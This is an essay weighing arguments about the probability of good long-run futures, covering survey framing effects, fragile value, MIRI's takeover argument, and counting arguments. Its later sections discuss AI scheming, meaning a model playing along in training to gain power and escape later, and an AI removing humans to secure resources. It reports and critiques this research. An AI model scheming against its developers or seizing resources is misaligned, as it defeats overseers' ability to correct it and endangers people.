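On this model, ignorance pulls people toward one half only when they are thinking of two outcomes, as the question "Will the future go well?" encourages them to do. A question that listed extinction, dystopia, a middling future and flourishing would pull their estimate of flourishing toward one quarter. People's answers would therefore depend on which outcomes are listed, the same problem that philosophers' examples raise for the principle of indifference.

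Ding and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, repeated the 2003 experiments with 603 Americans recruited through Prolific, a website for finding research participants. The study was a Registered Report, so the journal reviewed the plan before they collected the data. They described the replication as mostly successful. Partition dependence appeared in several of the original scenarios, but the effects were weaker. The pull toward equal shares is probably real, but it may usually be weaker than it appeared in the first experiments.

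Allowing people to give a range doesn't remove the effect. In the two studies in *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities*, untrained participants gave lower and upper probabilities that depended on how the question divided up the possible outcomes. Someone who knows nothing could avoid this by answering "anywhere from 0 to 1", however many outcomes the question listed.

### People who doubt their own answer

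Two people with the same information can differ in how confident they are that they have worked out the right probability from it. *Cognitive Uncertainty*, by the economists Enke and Graeber (2023), measured this confidence and compared it with the answers people gave.

One of their experiments had 500 participants and used two bags, A and B, each holding 100 red and blue balls. A computer chose a bag at random, with a known chance of choosing A, and then drew one or more balls from it. Participants saw the balls and estimated the probability that the computer had chosen bag A. A more accurate estimate gave them a better chance of winning $10.

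Every round had a correct answer. For example, suppose the chance of choosing bag A is 10 percent, A has 75 red balls and B has 25. If the computer draws one red ball, the probability of bag A is

(0.10 × 0.75) ÷ (0.10 × 0.75 + 0.90 × 0.25) = 0.25

After each estimate, participants said how certain they were that it was within one percentage point of the best possible answer. Someone who was 70 percent certain had a *cognitive uncertainty* of 30 percent. Participants were at least a little unsure of 93 percent of their estimates.

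The less sure participants were, the less their estimates followed the correct answer. For each point that the correct answer rose, the estimate rose by about 0.71 points on average among participants with no cognitive uncertainty, but by only about 0.50 points among those with a cognitive uncertainty of 50 percent. According to the line Enke and Graeber fitted to the data, participants with no uncertainty would say about 83 percent on average when the correct answer was 90 percent, and about 27 percent when it was 10 percent. Participants with 50 percent uncertainty would say about 70 percent and 31 percent.

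That pattern could arise because some people are both less confident and worse at probability. To test whether difficulty itself pushes answers toward the middle, the economists made the problem harder for a random group of participants by replacing numbers with arithmetic. For example, 10 percent might appear as "(7×6/2 − 11)%". This raised cognitive uncertainty by 48 percent and moved the estimates closer to the middle, although the correct answers hadn't changed. An earlier experiment with 700 people made the problem harder in a different way and had a similar result.

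The pattern also appeared in forecasts about the real world. A thousand people estimated the chance that $100 invested in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, would be worth less than a certain amount a year later. The benchmark was how often this had happened in the past. For example, $100 had been worth less than $127 after a year in 75 percent of past cases. People who doubted their own estimates gave figures nearer to fifty-fifty, overestimating small probabilities and underestimating large ones.

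An unsure person can therefore look like an optimist on one question and a pessimist on another. The pull toward fifty-fifty makes them seem too worried about a disaster that is in fact very unlikely, and complacent about one that is very likely. These answers need not come from a general attitude to the future.

Enke and Graeber explain their results with a weighted average like the one above, in which people mix their own reasoning with a default answer. They estimated that the default in the experiments with bags was very close to one half. With only two bags, that could be an equal share for each outcome or the middle of the scale. To test which, they increased the number of possible outcomes from two to ten, which should lower the default if people start from equal shares. The results were mixed, so it isn't clear whether unsure people are drawn toward an equal share for each outcome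 or toward the middle of the scale.

Another possible explanation, which Enke and Graeber also accept, is that some people give up on the problem and guess at random. If their guesses are spread over the whole scale, the average will be near 50 percent even if none of them believes the probability is 50 percent.

These experiments concern cognitive uncertainty, or doubt about one's own reasoning, which isn't quite the same as deep uncertainty about the future. The question about stocks, for example, asked participants how sure they were that their guess was the best one given the information they had, leaving out any doubt caused by missing information. Someone who knows almost nothing about the long-run future might be certain that 50 percent is the best estimate they can make, and would then have no cognitive uncertainty.

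The questions about the bags also have a correct answer, and the stock market's past record at least offers a benchmark, so researchers can call a shift toward the middle an error. They have nothing comparable for the chance that humanity flourishes. Someone who answers 50 percent because the question is confusing has a poor reason for that number, but it could still be right.

### Percentages, odds and human extinction

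Changing the format of a question about extinction can affect the answers far more than any of this. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes a 2022 tournament in which specialists and skilled forecasters estimated risks to humanity. The institute also surveyed several hundred members of the public. According to a post that Bridget Williams wrote with the institute, they were college graduates, mostly from the UK and the US.

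In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, the institute's research director says the public first gave a median probability of 5 percent for human extinction by 2100 and 2 percent for extinction caused by AI. These figures fell between the skilled forecasters' and the specialists'. The researchers then went back to the same people with eight or ten examples of events with known probabilities, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and asked for the risks again, this time as odds of "1 in X".

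| Risk by 2100 | First median estimate | Median estimate as odds, after examples | Size of the fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 times |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 times |

The researchers had changed only the question, but they had changed both its format and its examples, and either change could have lowered the estimates. Readers commenting on the announcement proposed separating the two effects by showing people the same rare events as percentages, or by using odds with more common events as examples. One reader thought odds alone would have a large effect, because people mostly see them used for things like lotteries, while everyday percentages usually describe events that are neither very rare nor nearly certain.

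Rounding is another reason to expect higher estimates when people answer in percentages. Someone who thinks the chance of extinction is 1 in 30 million but wants to answer in whole percentages has to choose between 0 and 1. Zero would mean that extinction is impossible, which they don't believe. If they choose 1 percent to show that there is some risk, they overstate it by a factor of 300,000.

In the interview, Karger gave the example of Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission. By his account, a New York Times journalist asked her for the probability that AI would cause human extinction, and she replied that she had to be an optimist. When the journalist asked whether that meant zero, she said no, maybe 15 percent. Most people who took the second survey would probably have called themselves optimists too, but their median estimate was millions of times lower than hers.

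The lower estimates are not necessarily accurate. In a follow-up, the researchers removed the rarest events from the list of examples, and several people chose the lowest number that remained. These people may have been poor judges of small probabilities, or they may have used the lowest number to mean "very unlikely", much as other people use 50 to mean "no idea". Karger told 80,000 Hours that he wasn't sure how to interpret their answers.

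He also said that the Forecasting Research Institute had not yet tried the second format on specialists or skilled forecasters. One of its employees, commenting on the announcement in a personal capacity, was surprised by the size of the effect but expected it to be smaller in those groups, because most specialists had already thought about the risks and the forecasters were used to working with probabilities. That seems likely, but as another reader pointed out, the effect could be a thousand times smaller in these groups and still change their estimates enormously.

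Examples can also improve an estimate. During the interview, Karger asked the presenter, Luisa Rodriguez, to estimate the chance of dying from a bee or wasp sting in the United States. She guessed below 1 in a million. After he told her the chance for lightning was about 1 in 300,000, she decided that stings were probably more dangerous and changed her answer to 1 in 70,000. Karger said the true figure is around 1 in 50,000.

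Karger acknowledged that one success doesn't show that examples help in general. In early results from a larger experiment, with a few hundred participants, some ways of asking about rare events produced more accurate answers than others. Researchers can check accuracy for stings and lightning by comparing the answers with records of deaths. This may give them good reason to prefer one format when they ask about extinction, but they would still have to assume that what works for familiar dangers also works for an unprecedented one.

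## The argument that good outcomes are a small target

Some people who admit that they can't foresee the future expect it to go badly. They start from ignorance, like the people who answer fifty-fifty, but they count a great many possible futures instead of two. Their argument has four steps:

1. The future could go in a very large number of ways.
2. Only a few of those ways contain much of what people value.
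3. Someone who doesn't know which future will happen should spread their credence over all of them.
4. So a good outcome is unlikely unless something steers events toward the few good futures.

The *target* is the set of good futures. *Steering* is anything that gives those futures a higher probability than their share of all possible futures, such as people planning for them.

If there are N equally likely futures and G of them are good, the probability of a good outcome is G/N. Suppose the answers to twenty yes-or-no questions describe a future completely. There are then 2²⁰ possible futures, or 1,048,576. If a good future needs particular answers to ten of the questions, and the other ten make no difference, 2¹⁰ futures are good, or 1,024. The probability of a good outcome is

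1,024 ÷ 1,048,576 = 1/1,024

which is just under 0.1 percent. More than a thousand different futures are good, but they are still a tiny share of the total.

A good future can also be unlikely if it has to meet several independent requirements, because their probabilities multiply. With ten requirements and a 1/2 chance of meeting each, the probability is (1/2)¹⁰, or 1/1,024. The result depends heavily on how many requirements there are and how likely each one is to be met.

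| Chance of meeting each requirement | 3 requirements | 10 requirements | 50 requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12.5% | 0.1% | About 1 in a quadrillion |
| 90% | 73% | 35% | 0.5% |
| 99% | 97% | 90% | 61% |

The 50 percent in the first row comes from treating each requirement as equally likely to be met or not. Someone with good evidence that societies usually meet these requirements should use a lower row, where a good outcome may be likely.

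If G of N possible futures are good, guaranteeing a good outcome takes log₂(N/G) bits of steering, where each bit rules out half of the remaining futures without losing any good ones. With 1,024 good futures among 1,048,576, a guarantee takes log₂(1,024), or 10 bits. Seven bits would leave 8,192 futures and a 1/8 chance of a good one, and nine bits would leave 2,048 and a 1/2 chance. So anyone who accepts this count and still gives even odds is assuming nine bits of steering, and has to explain where it comes from.

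Step 3 is the rule of maximum entropy, so it needs a base measure, and real processes may favour some futures over others.

### Antipredictions

Eliezer Yudkowsky illustrated this way of thinking in his 2008 essay *Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc* with a news story about a new Australian lottery. An interviewer asked a man on the street for his chances of winning. "Fifty-fifty," the man said, "either I win or I don't." Yudkowsky thought the man had applied the principle of indifference to "win" and "not win" because the two descriptions sounded equally simple, even though the first covers one combination of lottery balls and the second covers millions.

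Yudkowsky calls "You won't win the lottery" an *antiprediction*. It is close to what someone would say if they spread their credence evenly over all the possible answers, but it sounds bold to people who are focused on a small group of them. A lottery player, for example, may demand proof that they will lose. Yudkowsky's other examples come from television science fiction, where many aliens have two arms, two legs and five fingers on each hand. Predicting that real aliens won't look like this requires no knowledge of alien biology, because the human body is one of a huge number of possible body plans. He says the same about the prediction that aliens will have no sense of humour.

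Yudkowsky's most ambitious example is about how long a self-improving AI would take to go from below human ability to far above it. He expects this to take either less than a week or more than a century. A processor that performs 2 billion steps a second takes about six days to perform 10¹⁵ steps and about 160 years to perform 10¹⁹, and he considers the range between these two numbers of steps a fairly small target. He responds to the odd precision of "less than a week" by pointing out that a week is about 10⁴⁹ Planck times, and that human timescales have no special place on an exponential scale that runs from the tiny Planck time to the age of the universe.

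Yudkowsky calls this a naive version of the argument, and its result depends on the scale. About 61 tenfold ranges separate the Planck time from the age of the universe, so if each range is equally likely, the four between 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁹ steps get about 7 percent of the probability. If the scale begins at one processor step, there are about 27 ranges and those four get 15 percent. If instead every year up to the age of the universe is equally likely, the chance that the change takes less than a century is below one in a hundred million.

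In the comments, one reader also objected that useful traits will be common among many kinds of minds, and that humans probably have a good share of them. Rhyme, for instance, would help any creature whose memory links words that sound alike, even though it looks like a human oddity. If humour is useful in a similar way, more minds will have it than if traits were spread evenly. Another reader replied that there are probably many other ways to solve the problems that humour solves, and that a mind with no social life might not benefit from it at all.

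The other objection was that listing the possible traits of a mind doesn't show which combinations can exist. A chart could have humour on one axis and curiosity on the other, but a working mind may not be physically possible at every point. This is a serious problem for step 1, because the share of good futures should be calculated only from futures that could happen, and nobody has a list of those.

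Yudkowsky was still confident enough in his wider view of AI to bet on it. In the same comments, he accepted $10 from a reader and promised to pay $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if somebody built a superintelligent AI without trying to make it friendly and the world didn't end. Leaving aside interest, the bet makes sense only if he put the chance of having to pay below 1 percent.

### What happens when one value is missing

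In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky defended step 2, the claim that few futures contain much of value. He argued that a future will be almost worthless unless the goals that shape it derive reliably and in detail from human morals. He thought a good future could still look very different from the present, and said he would be happy with a galaxy full of strange beings who enjoy things he couldn't begin to understand.

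Yudkowsky's examples are minds that have nearly all human values but lack one. A mind without boredom might find one excellent experience and repeat it forever. Another might want the feeling of making a discovery or helping a friend, but not care whether it had really done so. A third might make real discoveries without being conscious, so nobody would enjoy them, though Yudkowsky wasn't sure such a mind is possible. He thinks any of these omissions could ruin the future.

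One objection is that a mind this intelligent would notice that endless repetition is pointless. Yudkowsky answers that it would judge repetition by its own goals, which give it no reason to object. Another objection is that boredom must be useful to any mind, since it evolved in humans. He grants that exploration is useful to a mind with almost any goal, because it might find something better. But he argues that most such minds would explore only as much as was efficient and then repeat the best option they had found. He considers the human wish for novelty for its own sake a quirk of evolution.

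The examples make it plausible that a future can be good in nearly every way and still be worth very little. They don't show how many values are essential in this way or how likely each is to be missing, and Yudkowsky claims only that more than one is essential. With two essential values and an independent 1/2 chance of keeping each, a good future would still have a probability of 1/4. His much stronger conclusion, that the result would be dull and pointless "with very high probability", depends on his other arguments about how minds acquire their goals. He estimates that it relies on three quarters of what he had written for the blog Overcoming Bias.

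### Counting the goals of a superintelligent AI

In *The Problem*, which it posted on its website in February 2025 and on the forum LessWrong that August, MIRI argues that being unable to predict the details doesn't make good and bad outcomes equally likely. It says anyone who thinks otherwise is making the same mistake as a person who gives their lottery ticket a 50 percent chance of winning because it will either win or lose.

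MIRI claims that most goals a superintelligent AI might have would be very bad for people, and that most states of the world it might try to bring about would be incompatible with human life. Counting states of the world is weak evidence by itself, since nearly all possible arrangements of the atoms on Earth today would also contain no people.

MIRI gives more support for the claim about goals, explaining why so many different goals would lead to the same result. An AI with almost any goal could benefit from more energy and materials, including the ones people need to live. It would also have a reason to remove people, since they could build a rival AI with different goals. Or it might not care about people and build so much machinery that the waste heat made the planet uninhabitable. MIRI compares such an AI to the chess program Stockfish, which captures its opponent's pieces because that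 helps it win.

If this is right, an AI could be dangerous without having a goal hostile to people. Whether its goal is to solve equations or to manufacture some object, it would have a use for the same resources. The target is therefore limited to goals that give people's lives enough weight to protect them, plus any that happen to leave people alone.

MIRI also gives a reason to expect an AI's goals to miss the target. Natural selection favoured people who had many surviving descendants, but people ended up with goals such as eating sweet and fatty food, which was once a good guide to nutrition and is now a poor one. MIRI expects training to produce similarly unreliable substitutes for the goals developers want. It thinks nobody could have predicted the details of human goals, such as a love of slapstick comedy or a preference for ice cream that hasn't melted. Whether training picks at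 all evenly from the possible goals is a separate question.

Yudkowsky relied on the same reasoning in a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Patel suggested that an AI trained to predict human writing might keep people around because it needed them for data. Yudkowsky answered that if there were no people, the AI would no longer have to predict them. He added that one can always invent a motive that an AI could satisfy only by keeping people healthy and comfortable, but that every extra detail makes the story less likely. He advised people who lack a detailed model to work out what space of possibilities their maximum entropy distribution should cover. A listener who commented on *Eliezer on the Lunar Society podcast*, a forum post about the interview, liked this advice.

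Critics can make the same complaint about stories of disaster, which also have many details. Suppose a disaster requires five independent things to go wrong, each with a probability of 1/2, and every other future is good. The probability of a good outcome is then 31/32, or about 97 percent. If a good outcome instead requires five such things to go right, its probability is 1/32, or about 3 percent. The forecaster is equally ignorant about each of the five things in both cases.

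MIRI answers that many different pathways lead to disaster, so its case doesn't depend on any single story. In *Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc*, Yudkowsky favours arguments whose parts could each support the conclusion alone, since "A or B or C" is more likely than "A and B and C". That is a good reason to put little weight on the details of any one disaster. But a critic can reply that all of MIRI's pathways share several requirements, including an AI that pursues long-term goals and is powerful enough to defeat humanity. MIRI argues for each of these separately, and it needs those arguments, because we can't tell from ignorance alone whether good outcomes or bad ones require more things to happen.

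### Near-best futures when humanity survives

In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill make a version of the argument that assumes humanity survives. They ask how much of the achievable value people would then achieve. They call a near-best future "eutopia". They compare every future with a *best feasible* one, defined as a future at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. A *mostly-great* future has at least 50 percent of the value of a best feasible one.

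Moorhouse and MacAskill measure the value of a future by comparing gambles. They give extinction a value of 0 and a best feasible future a value of 1. A future is worth 0.5 if getting it for certain would be exactly as good as a coin toss between the two. A mostly-great future has to be worth at least 0.5, which makes it a demanding standard.

According to the *easy eutopia* view, a wide range of futures would be near-best, so society could reach one without aiming for anything very specific. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare this to sailing to a large island close to port. They think the island is small. Their estimate of its size leaves out any serious, coordinated effort to find it, and they don't claim that a small target is unlikely to be reached. As Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* points out, very few ways of shaping metal produce an aircraft, but aircraft are common because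 people design them.

Moorhouse and MacAskill begin with the present world, which many moral views imply has a flaw so serious that the world loses much of its potential value. The views disagree about what the flaw is. For an environmentalist it might be the destruction of ecosystems, for an opponent of abortion the more than 70 million abortions performed each year, and for a cosmopolitan the millions of children who die from easily preventable diseases. They add that people often don't recognise such flaws at the time. In societies with slavery, for example, even its victims did not always see it as wrong.

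One might expect freedom and wealth to remove these flaws. To test this, Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a *common-sense utopia*, in which a hundred billion people live wonderfully happy lives. They are free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others, bargaining has replaced war, and animals suffer very little. This future could still fall far short of the best in ways its inhabitants wouldn't notice:

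- It might be far too small, if a galaxy full of happy people is billions of times better than one solar system of them.
- People might own conscious digital beings as property. Or they might give them full voting rights and lose control of society to a fast-growing digital majority, which would be a disaster if human values have special importance.
- People might fill the future with machines that feel constant bliss, when a good life also needs knowledge and friendship. They might also make the opposite mistake.
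- The first people to reach other star systems might claim nearly all the resources that will ever be available and waste them.

Moorhouse and MacAskill show how a single flaw could remove most of a future's value by treating that value as the product of several factors, each between 0 and 1. For example, if the factors are 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87, their average is 0.78 but their product is about 0.02.

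Suppose a future's value is the product of five independent factors, each equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The average factor is 0.5, but the average value of a future is (1/2)⁵, or about 0.03. A future better than three quarters of the others has a value of only 0.034. One at the 99.9th percentile, which Moorhouse and MacAskill treat as the best feasible future in this example, has a value of about 0.48. Only about 1.5 percent of futures are at least half that good.

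*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* calls it a major mistake to use only positive factors, because people could easily produce a future that is worse than nothing. Including such futures would lower the average, but it wouldn't make near-best futures more common. The review also says that with hundreds of factors, an average future might have only about 10⁻²⁰ of the value of a near-best one. The model gives a gap of about that size for the median future, which with 200 factors is worth roughly 10⁻²¹ of one at the 99.99th percentile. This is weak evidence about the real world, because nobody knows how many factors there are or whether multiplying them is right.

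### Fussy and easygoing views of value

The size of the target also depends on what is valuable. Moorhouse and MacAskill call a moral view *fussy* if mostly-great futures are very unlikely on that view, say below 1 percent, assuming humanity survives and tries no harder than it does today to bring about the best outcomes. On an *easygoing* view, such futures are more likely. After comparing several kinds of moral view, they conclude that most plausible views are fussy.

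On the simplest kind of view, value has no upper limit and grows in proportion to the resources that people use well. Humanity could eventually reach about 20 billion galaxies, so an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would have about one 20-billionth of the value of the best feasible future. Moorhouse and MacAskill think the best uses of resources are far better than most others, so even a society that reached all of those galaxies would have to use most of its resources in nearly the best way to come close to that value. As one piece of evidence, they mention a survey in which over half the respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense.

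On other views, the value of the universe has an upper limit, and each addition counts for less as the total nears it. These views are hardly easier to satisfy if the universe is vast and contains many other civilisations, because humanity could then change the total only slightly, and over such a small range value still grows almost in proportion to resources.

There may also be a limit on the value that humanity itself can add. If the limit is low enough, a common-sense utopia around one star might get more than halfway to it. But suppose we total good and bad things separately, with the same limit for each. A civilisation spread over all 10²² reachable stars would then fail to be mostly great if one part in 10²² of it were bad. The bad part would be as large as a star system, and that much bad would cancel more than half of the greatest possible good.

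The easygoing option is to subtract the bad from the good first and apply the limit only to what remains. A future can then contain a lot of suffering and still be mostly great. Moorhouse and MacAskill find this implausible because a tiny change can have an enormous effect. If a million galaxies of suffering exactly cancelled out a much larger number of happy ones, that future would be no better than extinction, but adding one small utopia around a single star would make it mostly great.

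| How value works | What a mostly-great future needs | Type of view |
|---|---|---|
| No limit, in proportion to resources | Most reachable resources, in nearly their best use | Fussy |
| Limit on the value of the whole universe | Almost the same, if the universe is vast | Fussy |
| Low limit on what humanity adds, good and bad totalled separately | Almost nothing bad | Fussy |
| Low limit on what humanity adds, bad subtracted from good first | A large enough surplus of good | Easygoing |

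In this comparison, Moorhouse and MacAskill consider only views that rank every possible future and satisfy the standard axioms for comparing gambles. The table therefore omits the view that two very different civilisations can't be ranked against each other.

People who are unsure which moral view is right may not find the target narrow either. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine three equally likely views that value a common-sense utopia at 0.8, 0.8 and 0.0001 of the best feasible future. The average is about 0.53, just enough to count as mostly great. They reject this way of averaging because it treats the gap between extinction and the best feasible future as equally important on every view. In the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the reachable universe was over a billion times larger than people had thought. Under this method, that discovery would have cut the weight of a view with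 no limit on value to less than a billionth of what it had been, which seems absurd. They favour methods that give such views more weight, which make the target narrow again. But they admit that comparing moral views is very difficult, so I think people attracted to the easygoing view can reasonably keep some credence in a wide target.

### Survival is a larger target

A small chance of a near-best future doesn't imply a large chance of extinction. In the example with twenty questions, suppose survival needs the right answers to two of them, a decent future needs those two and two more, and a near-best future needs ten in all. Survival then has a probability of 1/4, a decent future 1/16 and a near-best future 1/1,024. Moorhouse and MacAskill assume survival from the start, so their argument can't be used to estimate the chance of extinction, even if they are right about near-best futures.

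For many dangers, extinction is the smaller target. A war or pandemic causes extinction only if it leaves no group of survivors anywhere that can recover. If ten isolated communities each have an independent 1/2 chance of surviving, the chance that at least one survives is 1,023/1,024. The arithmetic is the same as in the earlier example of ten requirements, except that here extinction is the outcome that must meet all ten.

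MIRI can reply that this arithmetic fails for a superintelligent AI. The communities' chances of survival would not be independent, because a single opponent would be looking for all of them, would have a reason to leave no survivors, and would be using up the resources they all need. This reply is strong if such an AI has the goals and abilities that MIRI expects. It doesn't apply to futures in general, so anyone who argues that survival is a small target has to explain what would make it difficult.

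### Value comes in degrees

Dividing futures into "good" and "bad" also hides large differences among those that miss the target. Suppose the best feasible future is worth 1 and has a 1 percent chance of happening. The average value is 0.01 if every other outcome is extinction, but about 0.80 if every other outcome is a common-sense utopia worth 0.8.

Moorhouse and MacAskill accept this point. They say the 50 percent mark has no special significance, since going from 10 to 20 percent of the best feasible value is worth as much as going from 45 to 55. Forethought's *Better Futures* uses averages in the same way. MacAskill's rough figures put the chance of survival at 80 percent and the value of a surviving future at 10 percent of the best feasible. On those figures, eliminating every risk to survival would raise the average value by 0.20 × 0.10, or 2 percent of the best. Making every surviving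 future as good as possible, without changing the chance of survival, would raise it by 0.80 × 0.90, or 72 percent.

A future can score low on this scale and still be a wonderful place to live. A participant in the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* warned against picturing futures worth a tiny fraction of the best as barren or hollow. Our own world with all the harm removed might score that low, and its joy and freedom would be just as real.

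Even when value is measured in degrees, the average is low if most futures score close to zero. On the view that value has no upper limit, a common-sense utopia that stays in one solar system scores almost the same as extinction, because the best feasible future is so much larger. Yudkowsky's *Value is Fragile* gives a different reason to expect low scores, which is that losing one essential value can leave a future with nothing worth having. People who would be content with a small, happy civilisation can ignore the first reason, but they still need an answer to the second.

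The choice of cut-off also affects published forecasts. Yudkowsky's forecasting question *If Artificial General Intelligence has an okay outcome* counts an outcome as "okay" only if it achieves at least 20 percent of the maximum attainable value. A common-sense utopia could fall below that cut-off, so a low probability of an okay outcome would not by itself mean that people are likely to live badly or die.

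### Good features that occur together

Multiplying ten halves to get 1/1,024 assumes that meeting one requirement doesn't change the chance of meeting the others. But good features often have a common cause. A society that governs itself well, for example, is more likely to prevent wars and to treat digital beings fairly.

Suppose there is a 1/2 chance that a society has good institutions. If it does, it meets each of ten requirements with a probability of 0.9. If it doesn't, the probability is 0.1. Each requirement still has an overall probability of 1/2, but the chance of meeting all ten is

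0.5 × 0.9¹⁰ + 0.5 × 0.1¹⁰ ≈ 0.17

or about 17 percent, which is nearly 180 times as high as 1/1,024. If the ten always occurred together, the chance would be 1/2.

Defenders of the small-target argument can answer that good features also conflict. On some views of population ethics, the best future has an enormous number of people with modestly good lives, and on others it has fewer people with much better lives. A society that does very well by one standard may do badly by the other. If two requirements each have a 1/2 chance of being met, the chance of meeting both can be anything from 0, if they are incompatible, to 1/2.

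In Moorhouse and MacAskill's model, the target wouldn't be large even if all five factors always had the same value. The average future would then be worth 1/6 instead of 1/32, and about 13 percent of futures would be at least half as good as the best, up from 1.5 percent. Most would still be less than half as good as the best, because a society that scores 0.8 on every factor has a total value of only 0.8⁵, or about 0.33.

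## Whether counting possible outcomes shows which are likely

A good future can be likely even if only a small share of possible futures are good. That share equals the probability of a good future only if the *selection process*, meaning whatever causes some possible outcomes to occur rather than others, picks among possible futures roughly evenly. A *counting argument* infers that X is more likely because there are more possible outcomes of kind X, which works for a fair lottery.

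Legs are common, even though hardly any random sequence of DNA would produce an animal with legs and most would produce nothing alive. Someone who knew only how rare such sequences are would wrongly expect a world without legs. Living things don't get their DNA from a random draw, and animals that could reach food and escape predators left more descendants.

In *Counting Arguments and AI*, the blogger Gyges finds the same mistake among creationists, some of whom put the chance of a biological structure arising at 1 in 10⁷⁷ or lower. They calculate the chance that the whole structure appears at once, but in evolution each generation's random mutations build on whatever survived the last generation.

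Suppose a useful sequence has 100 letters, each one of four kinds. There are 4¹⁰⁰ sequences of that length, or about 10⁶⁰, so a random draw would almost never produce the useful one. But if every correct letter helps a little, a process that changes one letter at a time and keeps each improvement can find the sequence in at most 300 tries.

Natural selection, by contrast, has no fixed target, and it gets stuck if a useful sequence has no useful neighbours. Gyges answers that working parts usually resemble other working parts. The proteins that let people see red and green, for example, are about 96 percent alike, so evolution could make one by modifying the other.

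None of this means that things tend to turn out well. Natural selection favours whatever leaves descendants, including parasites. Expecting AI to be safe requires a process that selects for safe AI as reliably as natural selection selected for legs, and nobody knows how hard that process would be to build.

### Carlsmith's two counting arguments

The best-known counting argument about AI concerns *scheming*, which means performing well in training to gain power later. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) examines the argument at length. Carlsmith is a philosopher who worked at Open Philanthropy when he wrote it and has since joined the AI company Anthropic.

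These AIs are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a very large number of adjustable values called parameters. Developers train them by *gradient descent*, in which an algorithm repeatedly makes small changes to the parameters in a direction that improves the network's score.

Suppose developers train an AI by rewarding it for collecting gold coins. An AI that isn't scheming gets a high score only if it wants something quite specific, such as the coins, something that nearly always goes with them, or the reward itself. A schemer could want paperclips, staples or happiness, as long as the goal is long-term. Any of these goals might give it a reason to collect coins during training, so that its developers don't change the goal. So more possible schemers than non-schemers would get high scores.

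The *strict* counting argument concludes directly from this that training will probably produce a schemer. Carlsmith doesn't rely on it, because it neglects how much training can select among AIs. It allows for some selection by counting only AIs that already score highly, but it assumes that training is equally likely to produce any of them.

Carlsmith compares this to guessing where a man called Bob had dinner in a town with ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one. If Bob picked a restaurant at random, the chance that he ate Chinese food is 10 in 11. But he may have chosen a cuisine first, and if he prefers Mexican food, the number of Chinese restaurants hardly matters.

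Carlsmith uses made-up numbers to show how quickly selection could outweigh a difference in counts. In his example, there are 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) schemers' goals for every other goal. If each step of training can rule out half of the remaining goals, 100 steps are enough to cancel that advantage. Training a very large model may take more than a million steps.

Those steps help only if they favour non-schemers, though. If schemers score just as well, even a million steps could pass without selecting between the two. Carlsmith thinks training probably puts schemers at a disadvantage, because they have to do extra reasoning. A schemer has to work out that it should play along, and keep checking whether it is time to escape.

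Carlsmith gives more weight to what he calls the *hazy* counting argument. He argues that there seem to be many ways for an AI to end up scheming and still score highly, so without a good reason to think training won't select a schemer, people should take the possibility seriously. He admits this is unprincipled. But he thinks the number of ways matters, since he wouldn't take as seriously the possibility of an AI that performs well because it wants its developers to get a pay rise.

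His overall estimate was about 25 percent, and it applies only to a goal-directed AI that is sophisticated enough to scheme and that developers have trained with standard methods.

### A parody about memorising answers

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, attacked both arguments by using the same reasoning to reach a conclusion known to be false. A network *overfits* if it fits its training examples but does badly on new ones. To do well on new examples, or *generalise*, it has to compute a fairly specific function (a rule that gives an answer to every possible question). A network that overfits can give almost any answers to questions it hasn't seen. More functions therefore overfit than generalise, so by this reasoning, training should produce a network that overfits.

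Belrose and Pope give a numerical example of this, using a task from *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (Caballero et al., 2022) in which a network learns to add two numbers of up to four digits. There are 100 million possible problems (10,000 × 10,000) and 19,999 possible sums, so the number of functions from problems to sums is 19,999 raised to the power of 100 million, which has more than 430 million digits.

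The training set had 992 problems. Requiring a function to get all of them right takes only about 4,270 digits off the number of possible functions, so an enormous number of functions fit the training set perfectly. Very few of these are good at addition. The share that get more than half of the other problems right was too small for Belrose and Pope's software to compute, but calculating with logarithms gives about 1 in 10 to the power of 185 million.

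If training were equally likely to produce any function that fits the training data, the network would get about one new problem in 20,000 right. But the trained networks generalised to new problems.

Belrose and Pope report that when developers scale the training settings properly, wider networks usually generalise better than narrow ones and never do worse. This contradicts another implication of the parody, that larger networks should do worse because they can represent more functions and most of the additional ones are bad.

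### Bad networks that training could have found

Networks can represent the bad functions, so the explanation isn't that these functions were counted by mistake. Huang, Emam, Tom Goldstein and colleagues had already shown this in *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* (2019) by searching for and finding networks that fit their training data but fail on everything else.

They first trained a network in the usual way to sort points in a spiral pattern into two classes. They then took networks from various stages of that training and trained them further with a "poisoned" score, which rewarded right answers on the training data and wrong answers on a second set of points from the same source. A network could do both because it had enough parameters to treat the two sets differently.

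The poisoned networks were almost perfect on the training data but only about as accurate as guessing on new points. The search found them near every stage of ordinary training that the researchers tried, so training had passed close to many bad networks and still ended at a good one. The researchers repeated the comparison with photographs of house numbers. In another experiment, they compared a neural network with a simpler linear model of similar size on a standard collection of small photographs.

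| Task | What the researchers trained | Accuracy on training data | Accuracy on new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points in a spiral | Network, ordinary training | Perfect | 98.5% |
| Points in a spiral | Network, poisoned training | Nearly perfect | Below 53% (chance is 50%) |
| House numbers | Network, ordinary training | 100% | 97.1% |
| House numbers | Network, poisoned training | 100% | 28.2% |
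| Small photographs | Network, ordinary training | 100% | 92% |
| Small photographs | Linear model, ordinary training | 100% | 49% |

Thirteen training methods all produced networks that generalised far better than the linear model. Huang and colleagues concluded that the main cause of this generalisation is the networks themselves, not the choice of training method.

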